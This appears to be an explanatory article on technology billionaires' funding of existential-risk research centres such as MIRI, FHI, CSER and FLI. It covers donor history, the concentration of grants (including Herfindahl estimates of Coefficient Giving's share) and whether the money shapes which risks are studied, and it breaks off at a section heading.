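# Technology billionaires and the funding of existential-risk research: why the centres depend on them and whether it shapes which risks are emphasised

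## What are existential-risk research centres, and what is the complaint about their money?

Existential-risk research centres are university institutes and non-profit organisations that mainly study how humanity might go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. Their usual subjects include advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The field is small and roughly two decades old, and people who made fortunes in software, internet companies and cryptocurrency have paid for much of its work. Critics say this money shifts the field's attention towards dramatic future dangers and away from harm that technology companies already do, for instance to their own workers.

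### What counts as an existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted disasters by how many people they reach and by whether those people can recover, calling a disaster "terminal" if they can't. A recession in one country is local and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk*, defined it as a risk that threatens to end intelligent life that began on Earth too early, or to bring about the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Most later writers start from this definition.

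The philosopher Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why the words about ending "too early" matter. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe. The part about lost potential covers futures in which people survive but live badly, such as under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. It also builds a value judgement into the definition, since somebody has to decide which development is desirable.

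Underpaying warehouse staff or selling a biased hiring tool can seriously harm people, but neither counts as an existential risk unless someone can show that it makes a global and irreversible disaster more likely. A centre that publishes nothing on labour conditions may therefore just be keeping to its subject. Whether donors influenced the choice of that subject is a separate question.

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a short history of the field, Beard and Torres divide it into three waves. Transhumanism, which welcomes the prospect of technology taking people beyond present human limits, shaped the first wave. The second grew out of longtermism and the effective altruism movement, both explained below.

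### The main centres

Four institutions come up again and again in this debate:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, dates from 2000 and spent years on the mathematics of keeping very capable AI systems in line with human values; MIRI now regards extinction as the default outcome and calls for a halt to AI development.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) worked at Oxford University from 2005 to April 2024, under Bostrom, on existential risk, AI, biological threats and the ethics of enhancing human abilities.
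- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge University since 2012, studies extinction-level threats from technology, with work on biological engineering and climate as well as AI.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit from 2014, campaigns and gives grants to other researchers; in March 2023 it published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

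A centre's legal form affects who holds power over it. MIRI and FLI run their own affairs, but a university institute has a host as well as donors, and the host can have more power. Sandberg (2024), one of the Future of Humanity Institute's longest-serving researchers, reports in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money from 2020 onwards, and in late 2023 announced it would not renew the remaining contracts.

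### AI safety, AI ethics, effective altruism and longtermism

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems. Its technical side includes interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a system, and alignment, which tries to make a system pursue the goals people want it to. The existential-risk centres did much to start the field, but not everyone in it works on extinction risk.

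AI ethics focuses on harms such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power. It draws on law, sociology and the study of technology as well as computer science, and much of it concerns systems already in use. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a study of the donors and organisations around AI safety, Campos and Schiff warn that the labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" oversimplify many people's views, because both camps worry about misinformation, manipulation and lost jobs and want independent audits of AI systems.

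Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Its followers ask what a gift would change that wouldn't have happened anyway. As Campos and Schiff explain the reasoning, paying an eleventh team achieves little if ten others are already chasing the same result. The movement therefore favours neglected problems, and threats to humanity's survival looked neglected.

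Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The argument is that people yet to be born may vastly outnumber those alive now, so a small cut in the chance of extinction could outweigh large benefits today. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) write in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case concentrates on a small set of risks to that far future. Some people accept effective altruism but reject longtermism, and may give only to malaria prevention, for example. It is also possible to worry about extinction without holding any view about the far future, because extinction would kill everybody now living.

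### How money reaches a centre, and what control stays with the donor

"Funding" covers arrangements that leave the donor with very different amounts of control.

| Form | What the donor settles at the start | What the donor can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gift without conditions | The recipient and the amount | Decline to give again |
| Restricted grant | The project, the period and often the expected results | Hold back instalments or refuse renewal if the work strays |
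| Endowment (a fund that the centre invests, spending the returns) | The purpose of the fund | Little, beyond insisting on the founding terms |
| Regranting (money to an intermediary who chooses the final recipients) | The intermediary, and perhaps a broad theme | Stop supplying the intermediary |

FHI worked under several of these. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was a European Union study of human enhancement. Sandberg recalls that the staff set out to produce the required "deliverables" while protecting some time for the questions they cared about. He also quotes a complaint, from years when the institute was short of money, that a lack of unrestricted funds forced it to chase academic grants and do less relevant work. Public and academic funders, then, also influence what a centre studies.

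Much later the institute received two large grants from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Sandberg calls the money unrestricted and says it let the institute expand in the directions its staff thought most valuable. He also describes the funder as aligned with the institute's mission. A donor who attaches no conditions still chooses whom to trust, and may choose people who already share the donor's judgement.

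A large, lasting gift to a university can also reach a research centre as short-term funding. In 2005 the philanthropist James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. A small portion of it started FHI, initially for three years only, so the institute's staff needed to seek renewal.

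With regranting, the researcher may never deal with the original donor. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015. FLI ran a grant competition with the money, and FHI researchers received $1.8 million in its first round. Coefficient Giving is a much larger intermediary. Its professional staff choose the recipients, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is hard to tell from a grant announcement how much freedom such staff have from the donors.

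### The complaint, in five parts

After FLI published its 2023 letter, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell objected that it took many questionable ideas for granted and set out priorities that benefit FLI's supporters. She added that ignoring harms already under way was a privilege that some people do not have. Her objection combines points about who gains, what gets attention and who loses. The wider complaint about technology money also combines these points, and it is easier to examine as five claims.

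1. *The centres depend on a few donors.* Campos and Schiff argue that a movement which relies on a small number of wealthy people takes on those people's risks, and they cite the scandal around Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur. The claim concerns shares of the money, and a count of donors can mislead. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* reports thousands of donors since 2000, alongside a short list of those who have given at least $500,000, among them a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, a developer of Skype and the foundation of a PayPal co-founder.

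2. *The donors have interests at stake.* A technology donor may own part of a company whose conduct researchers could criticise, or may simply be friends with the people who run it. Campos and Schiff note that social ties between AI developers and AI safety funders are unusually close, and think that such ties may make it harder to fund work hostile to the industry's leaders.

3. *Apocalyptic framing pleases them.* On this account, a warning that technology could end the world also tells a technologist that his field is immensely powerful and that his gift might help to save everyone. A study of wages and injuries in his warehouses casts him as the cause of the problem.

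4. *Their money changes what researchers study.* Here the critic needs a comparison with the research that would exist if the same sums had come from somewhere else, or had never come.

5. *Present harms lose by it.* This is the distraction claim: attention to extinction reduces attention to damage that companies and their products already do. The attention in question could be grant money, newspaper space or the time of lawmakers. Campos and Schiff describe a standoff in which some on the AI ethics side call extinction fears overblown and a distraction, while some on the AI safety side reply that a catastrophe would dwarf the harms their critics study.

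Any of these claims can be true without the others. A centre might owe its whole budget to one person who set up an endowment and had no further contact. Donors might enjoy apocalyptic talk and have shares to protect, yet fund work that researchers had chosen long before. Money could also change what the field studies, by shifting research from nuclear war to AI, without affecting the study of labour conditions. The distraction claim could be true with no donor involved, if editors prefer stories about the end of the world.

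Money can change a research field in more than one way, and some of those ways do not depend on researchers being insincere. The donors' interests are therefore not enough to establish that the research is biased, as critics sometimes assume, and pointing to the researchers' sincerity, as defenders sometimes do, is not enough to rule bias out.

### Selection, steering and self-censorship

Suppose a small centre can afford one big study a year. Its director, Ana, is choosing between a study of AI systems that escape human control and a study of how AI companies treat the contract workers who label their training data. Her main donor made his fortune in an AI company that uses such workers. Ana chooses the first study. This could have come about in several ways.

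Selection means that donors pay for people who already hold a view, so the view becomes more prominent without anyone changing their mind. Suppose Ana has always thought runaway AI a more urgent problem than contract labour. A donor reads her essays, agrees with them and funds her centre. He turns down Ben, who wanted to open a centre on contract labour and now does other work. Ana is under no pressure and believes what she publishes, but because of the donor's choice there is another centre on runaway AI and still none on contract labour.

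Steering means that researchers change their topics or conclusions because of what donors will fund. In this version, Ana would rather study the contract workers, but she studies runaway AI because the donor's grant pays only for that. It would also be steering if she softened a finding to secure the next grant.

Self-censorship means that researchers avoid criticism or topics they expect donors to dislike, without being asked to. Suppose the donor's gift carries no conditions and he has never mentioned contract workers. Ana drops the labour study anyway, because she guesses it would annoy him and he might not give again. She may have misjudged him, but nobody will find out because she never raised it.

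Or the donor may have changed nothing. Ana might have made the same choice whoever paid her, and Ben might have found another backer.

The published study looks the same in every version, so interviewing Ana about her sincerity settles little. To detect selection, an investigator has to look for people like Ben, most of whom leave no publications. Steering might show up as a change of topic soon after a grant arrives, though new evidence can also prompt such a change. Self-censorship may leave only abandoned drafts and private conversations, or no evidence at all.

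A gift without conditions would free Ana from the terms that steered her, but she would still worry about next year's funding. An endowment would also remove most of that worry, but it wouldn't help Ben, because the donor had already chosen Ana.

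## Who funds the field now, and how concentrated is the money?

A donor's decision to turn Ben away matters more if he had few others to ask. Only about a dozen organisations give substantial amounts to AI safety, and in 2025 Coefficient Giving gave more than all the others combined.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its grants against biological threats, another of the field's main subjects, grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and had passed $150 million by late summer 2026.

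These are commitments, some of which run for years. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will research alignment. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control potentially deceptive AI systems, gets more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gets $68 million over three. Part of the 2026 total will therefore pay salaries in 2028, so treating it as one year's spending would overstate how fast the field is growing.

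The figures also date quickly. In March 2026, Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By the autumn, that giving was on course to reach almost three times the 2025 figure.

Moskovitz and Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which held about $10 billion according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). Not all of Coefficient's money is theirs. According to Berger's letter, other donors supplied over $200 million, roughly a fifth, of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025 across all its causes, which include malaria and farm animals. The proportion from other donors could be higher or lower within AI safety, so Coefficient's share of the field's funding is not the same as Moskovitz and Tuna's.

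Few people decide which grants to make. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guesses that between 30 and 60 people worldwide do this kind of grantmaking, across all funders. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This change speeds up grants and gives individual grantmakers more say relative to their managers, but a researcher who fails to convince the relevant grantmaker has few others to ask for funding.

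### Other donors in the field

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which granted about $35 million in 2025 and planned to grant $20–40 million in 2026. Most of the money goes to reducing existential risk from AI. Tallinn was once among the field's largest donors, and his fund now gives about a tenth of what Coefficient gives.

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy people on their giving and runs its own funds. In 2025 it directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects, some on nuclear weapons. Longview is an intermediary, so this money came from multiple donors, and some of it may also be counted in the totals of the organisations that pass it on.

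In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cryptocurrency that FLI valued at about $665 million. FLI can go on spending this gift for years, but totals of 2025 donations leave it out, while all-time totals include it in full and make FLI's share of the field's current income look far larger than it is.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company OpenAI, could in time become a far larger funder than any of these. It owns 26 percent of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Its record of funding AI safety is short. In 2024 it gave about $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling systems more capable than people.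 In 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI’s Foundation To Donate $40.5 Million In Grants to US Nonprofits* reports.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised $1 billion over the following year. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) describes a programme covering medical research, jobs and children's mental health, and adds that an earlier $25 billion commitment had no time frame. One branch of the programme, "AI resilience", includes the safety of AI models, but also the protection of young users and preparation for natural epidemics. The $1 billion should therefore not all be counted as AI safety funding, and the share that counts depends on how one classifies, for example, a grant for epidemic monitoring.

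### Governments, research councils and older foundations

The clearest example of state money is the Alignment Project, a grant programme that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the programme had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. The £27 million does not include the institute's spending on its own research.

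Even this programme takes private money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences, which is funded by a former head of Google, as well as UK Research and Innovation, the body that runs Britain's research councils. Researchers with these grants are paid by a government agency, which is a real difference from relying on a private donor, but some of the money still comes from the technology industry.

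Older charitable foundations have mostly funded other work. In October 2025 ten of them launched Humanity AI, with $500 million to spend over five years. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) lists its priorities as democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security. The initiative is much closer to AI ethics than to existential risk. At $100 million a year, it is less than a third the size of Coefficient's AI safety programme in 2025.

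The members include Ford and MacArthur, whose money did not come from software, but also Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and the Omidyar Network, which the founder of eBay set up. Omidyar had earlier joined Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, in a fund for research on bias and accountability in AI, to which Hoffman gave $10 million in 2017. Some technology donors therefore pay for work on present harms. Anyone who claims that technology money as such leads to talk of extinction has to explain these cases, though the sums are small compared with what Coefficient spends.

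### Weiss-Blatt's map

The best-known attempt to add up the field's money is by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and culture researcher who persistently criticises what she regards as AI doom-mongering. In her October 2026 map, she puts the total at $2.879 billion and attributes about 71% of it to Coefficient Giving. An earlier version came to more than $1 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that she traced much of that money to a few donors linked with effective altruism, naming Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and that the White House adviser David Sacks used the earlier version to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured.

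Weiss-Blatt's dislike of the field is no reason to reject her numbers, since Coefficient publishes many of its grants and anyone can check those entries. But three features of the map limit what one can infer from it.

First, Weiss-Blatt adds past grants to projections. A projection may never turn into a payment, as happened with much of what Bankman-Fried promised before his company collapsed in 2022. Second, a running total doesn't show how much was given in any particular year. Third, the map covers far more than research. Her earlier work included hundreds of groups that campaign for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, which are not existential-risk research centres even if the same person funds both.

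### How concentrated is it?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. Take each funder's share of the total as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of each funder's share of the money. A field with a single funder scores 1, and one with ten equal funders scores 0.10. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its score is above 0.18. Philanthropy isn't a market in their sense, but the threshold is a rough point of comparison.

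By Weiss-Blatt's figures, Coefficient's 71% share adds 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.50, to the index. The other 29% would add almost nothing if it came from many tiny funders, and 0.08 if it all came from one. The index for her map is therefore between 0.50 and 0.59, about what two funders of equal size would produce.

Removing the projections could raise or lower Coefficient's share, depending on whose giving they cover. Suppose $500 million of the money on the map is projected. Without it, Coefficient's share falls to 65% if Coefficient was expected to give all of it, and rises to 86% if other funders were.

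Figures for a completed year are safer to use than the map. In 2025 Coefficient committed $351 million, Longview directed about $50 million and Tallinn's fund gave about $35 million. Rough public estimates put smaller funders' contributions at about $60 million. The total is about $495 million, Coefficient's share is again 71%, and the index is 0.52. The agreement with Weiss-Blatt is partly luck, because the two totals cover different years and recipients, but it suggests that her headline share isn't merely a product of counting money that nobody has given yet.

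What moves the result much more is the choice of whose spending to include.

| What goes into the total | Coefficient's share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt's map as it stands | 71% | 0.50–0.59 |
| The map without $500 million of Coefficient projections (supposed) | 65% | 0.42–0.54 |
| The map without $500 million of other funders' projections (supposed) | 86% | 0.74–0.76 |
| Philanthropic giving in 2025 only | 71% | 0.52 |
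| 2025, plus the whole Alignment Project (about $36 million) as one funder | 66% | 0.46 |
| 2025, plus a year of Humanity AI ($100 million) as one funder | 59% | 0.39 |
| 2025, plus five AI companies spending $100 million each on their own safety work (supposed) | 35% | 0.18 |

The Alignment Project makes little difference, even with all of its money counted in one year, as it is in the table. Humanity AI makes more, but it counts only if "the field" means research on AI's effects in general. Company spending could change the result completely. The $100 million in the last row is an invented figure, because companies' spending on safety teams is mostly salaries and computing time and rarely listed separately in their accounts. Still, another $207 million from any source outside Coefficient would have pushed Coefficient's 2025 share below half.

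Whether company spending should count depends on the question. It should if the question is who pays for safety research of every kind. Ben can hardly ask AI companies to pay for a study of their own contract workers, so the figure of 0.52 better describes his situation. A critic who wants to know how far the field relies on the technology industry would also count company money, but would group it with Coefficient's as money from that industry.

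A fifth of Coefficient's money overall comes from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. If the same is true of its AI safety money, the couple's own share of the 2025 total is about 57%, which contributes 0.32 to the index instead of 0.50. Ownership of the field's money would then be a little less concentrated than it looks, but control over grants would not, because the other donors still rely on Coefficient's staff to choose the recipients.

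### The expected wave of AI money

All these shares could soon be out of date. Berger expects wealth from AI companies to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that this is a modelled projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares on the stock market. The figure covers giving to all causes, but less than 1% of it would match everything Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025.

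Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), which puts the combined holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, a promise worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares and plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund.

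The size of the founders' promise shows how soft such numbers are. Some months before the listing, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* worked out that the same pledge would come to about $38 billion. It has since roughly tripled without anybody promising anything more, and a fall in the share price would shrink it just as easily. (Transformer is a news site about AI, and its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

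Hardly any of this money can have reached a research centre yet, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. It is also unclear whether they will choose AI safety when they can. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's main AI laboratory combined. But effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare, and charities in both areas have been preparing for the money.

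Coefficient itself is responding mainly outside AI. On 30 November it and Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion for health programmes in poor countries, including $2 billion for work on malaria. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that the two funders expect much more philanthropic money in the coming years, from Good Ventures and others, and want projects ready to absorb it. They had already increased their health giving in July for the same reason, so the listing did not cause the November commitment, though it must have strengthened the forecast.

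If hundreds of newly rich employees start giving to AI safety, the Herfindahl index will fall. Ben will have more people to approach, and one grantmaker's refusal will matter less. But the index treats donors as independent, and these donors will all have made their money from the same few companies.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Chen, who runs the small-grants platform Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily exposed to AI. Moskovitz and Tuna held a stake in Anthropic and moved it into a non-profit vehicle in 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. One commenter on Chen's questions thought the chance of such a crash was above 10%. Nobody has a good way to estimate that chance, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact figure. If donors'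 fortunes rise and fall together, the field can lose most of its income in one bad year, however many donors it has.

### University centres are a separate case

These totals don't show how much a particular centre depends on technology money. If ten funders of equal size each paid the whole budget of one centre, the index for the field would be a low 0.10, yet every centre would depend on a single donor. One funder may also dominate the field while an individual centre gets most of its income from somewhere else.

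University centres are the most likely to be in that second position. They can apply to research councils, which rarely support campaign groups, and they are small enough for one traditional foundation to sustain. The Leverhulme Trust, whose wealth comes from a Victorian soap manufacturer, gave £10 million over ten years to set up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which studies both the long-term prospects of AI and its present effects. That is £1 million a year, less than 0.5% of Coefficient's AI safety commitments in 2025. A grant of that size can pay for much of a university centre but barely changes the total for the whole field.

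Little of Coefficient's recent growth in funding has gone to university centres. The three large grants it singles out, to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch, all go to organisations outside universities. However, the best-known training programme it funds, MATS, began as a side project of some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Coefficient gave the project $250,000 in 2019, and the first group had five fellows. MATS is now a separate organisation that takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

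A university centre with ample donor money may still not survive if its host turns against it, as Oxford's philosophy faculty did with the Future of Humanity Institute. Redwood avoids that risk because it has no host, but it would have nobody to pay its rent if Coefficient stopped funding it.

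## Why did the centres come to rely on technology fortunes?

Ordinary academic funders had understandable reasons to avoid a new field with no discipline of its own, little track record and no data on the events it studied. Some people with technology fortunes already moved in the same circles as the field's founders. The field also cost so little at first that one donor could pay for nearly half an institute.

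### What academic funders wanted

Sandberg finds it surprising that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) started at all. He writes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home in one discipline, and FHI began with none of these.

Having no home discipline was a problem because research councils usually send an application to experts in its subject. A study of whether an AI system could escape human control may draw on philosophy, computer science and economics, and specialists in any one of these can judge only part of it. FHI had the same problem inside Oxford, where it belonged to the philosophy faculty. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to make a senior appointment there from another discipline.

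FHI also found it hard to offer funders a clear target. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing, and in 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about AI alone. A funder who had paid for the planned book would have received a different one. Grants were also short for such open-ended work, and Sandberg advises anyone who wants to repeat the experiment to value long, loosely restricted funding above a large sum. But FHI also chose to hire people for only two or three years, because university employees were so hard to dismiss, and it offered perhaps 30% of its hires an extension.

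The hardest problem was finding evidence, because nobody can collect a sample of human extinctions and even the record of past disasters is misleading. People can only look back on a history their ancestors survived, so the deadliest kinds of event seem rarer than they are. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named this bias the "anthropic shadow".

Very small probabilities bring another difficulty, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg analysed at FHI. Suppose a physicist calculates that a new particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the planet. The calculation itself may be flawed, so the full risk is

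P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

If a calculation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed calculation leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the risk from a flaw is one in a million. That is a thousand times the physicist's figure, and it depends on two guesses. Grant reviewers can check the physics, but they have no experiment that would settle the guesses.

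FHI could still win public money for more conventional work, such as its European Union study of human enhancement, a topic that medical ethicists already recognised, but this work was peripheral to what it wanted to do. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute's small staff produced 40 journal papers and five books.

Philanthropists who wanted evidence of results could be as cautious as research councils. Karnofsky (2011), then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute at the time. He already agreed that a hostile AI more capable than people would be an existential risk, but he doubted that this team could do anything about it. He saw few impressive publications, no patents and no commercial inventions, and he noticed that the people best placed to judge the team's arguments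 mostly ignored them. In reply, the staff named their two most impressive supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

### How the founders knew people with money

In the 1990s, Bostrom, Sandberg and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, all belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists. Ough (2025) adds in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on FHI's history, that the community included people who later helped to start cryptocurrency. Of the twelve donors that MIRI lists as having given at least $500,000, five made their money in cryptocurrency, three of whom gave anonymously. The founders therefore shared a community with some of cryptocurrency's pioneers before it produced fortunes, though this doesn't show how any of the five donors came to give.

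The next contacts came through the rationalists, a community that formed around Yudkowsky's online essays on how to think more clearly. MIRI also moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the years after 2004 and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In the same period it gained Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, as a donor, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to Thiel, who became its first investor, so people concerned about AI's risks and people building AI shared an early funder.

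Thiel was used to ideas that conventional funders found odd. In 2006 he promised $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation for research on postponing ageing, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006). He later invited wealthy people in Silicon Valley to an event for eight unusual organisations, including MIRI and a group that wanted to build settlements at sea. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* estimates that about 200 came. Thiel offered to match up to $1,000 from each guest to each organisation, which could have cost him about $1.6 million if every guest had given the maximum to all eight.

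Giving money for a small chance of a huge benefit resembles venture investing, where an investor expects most companies to fail and hopes that one success will pay for the rest. Someone who became rich that way may not find such giving absurd. A research council, by contrast, has to defend each grant to taxpayers and rejected applicants.

Tallinn took more persuading. MIRI's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to their arguments and had found none. He then offered to match other people's gifts. In a message that the Singularity Institute used for fundraising, he explained that humanity would lose its dominance to machines this century. He tried hard to test the arguments, but he did so in a region where many people already took them seriously.

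These donors needed to give only small sums. MIRI was spending around $500,000 a year in 2011. It had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, and Thiel gave $250,000 of that, or between 36% and 50%. If he had stopped, the institute would have had to cut its work sharply or replace him quickly.

### The founding gifts, and what arrived

James Martin, who paid for FHI's start, made his fortune as a computing consultant and author. In June 2005 he gave Oxford £60 million, or $100 million, according to Guinnessy (2005) in *Oxford tackles the future*. The Oxford Martin School, which the gift created, also gives the figure as $100 million, but Ough and some other later writers say it was more than £70 million. FHI received £1.3 million of the School's money between 2006 and 2012, around 2% of the original gift.

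Martin told Guinnessy that researchers had become too specialised to solve humanity's biggest problems, a complaint about universities that FHI's founders shared. Bostrom had appeared in a documentary that Martin produced. When a colleague mentioned that Martin planned to fund research on the future, Bostrom took his case to Oxford's fundraising office. According to stories told inside FHI, Bostrom won Martin over while sitting beside him at a dinner. Bostrom told Ough he could no longer remember which dinner happened when, and Martin died in 2013, so the story remains anecdotal.

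Martin's School gave FHI another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. Sandberg estimates that the School supplied 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016, the insurer Amlin 20%, and private donors the remaining 20%. Amlin's £0.9 million paid for research on whether insurers that use the same catastrophe models might all fail together. Sandberg considers that work useful but not a natural fit for the institute.

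The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge began with a chance meeting. The philosopher Huw Price has written that he met Tallinn in 2011, when they shared a taxi in Copenhagen. They founded the centre with the astronomer Martin Rees, and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director. CSER's *Support us* says that none of its work would be possible without donors.

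A more recent gift to CSER also came through a friendship. Carl Feinberg, who made his money in software for global markets, knew Rees and admired him as a scientist. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* reports that Feinberg endowed a professorship in global risk at CSER with several million dollars. He is a technology donor, but he came to the subject through physics, and because the post is endowed, its holder will not have to ask him for more money.

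Elon Musk publicly praised *Superintelligence*, and his $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed in 2015. That July, FLI's first round of grants awarded about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, to 37 projects. The $1.8 million that went to FHI researchers was about a quarter of the round. Ough calls Musk's gift the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. The gift also created a lasting association between Musk and FHI. When the institute closed nine years later, the *Guardian*'s headline called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher", although other funders had given FHI far more.

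In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and other backers, including Thiel, launched OpenAI as a non-profit and announced commitments of $1 billion. They said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. In March 2024 OpenAI stated that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, is less than a seventh of the amount pledged. Counting the full $1 billion as technology money for AI safety would therefore overstate the funding, especially since OpenAI was building AI systems as well as studying their risks.

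Matching offers also need checking, because they pay out only if other people give. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported a $400,000 matching challenge that Thiel backed, but that figure alone doesn't show how much he paid. MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000 and lists it among past supporters. Martin's later matching offer to Oxford paid out in full. In March 2009 he promised $50 million if others gave as much, and the School reported that 30 donors had done so.

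### Open Philanthropy changes the scale

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) started in this field with modest sums. According to its own list, it gave FLI four general-support grants totalling $626,000 from 2017 to 2020. But it gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Those two grants were about three and a half times what FHI had received from the School, Amlin and private donors combined in its first eleven years.

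Oxford then prevented FHI from using much of the £13.3 million. The faculty lacked the administrative staff to hire as fast as the grant allowed, and it later stopped hiring altogether. The grant therefore makes FHI look almost wholly dependent on one donor when measured by awards, but rather less so when measured by spending.

Karnofsky, who had been unwilling to endorse MIRI in 2011, went on to lead Open Philanthropy, which also came to fund it. By April 2026 Open Philanthropy was MIRI's largest named donor, at $15.9 million. (MIRI's totals include matching money that a gift attracted, so Open Philanthropy itself may have paid somewhat less.) Thiel's $1.6 million had supported MIRI through the years when a careful evaluator would not. By the time Open Philanthropy began giving, its staff had more than a decade of MIRI's work to examine.

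### Two grants from traditional funders

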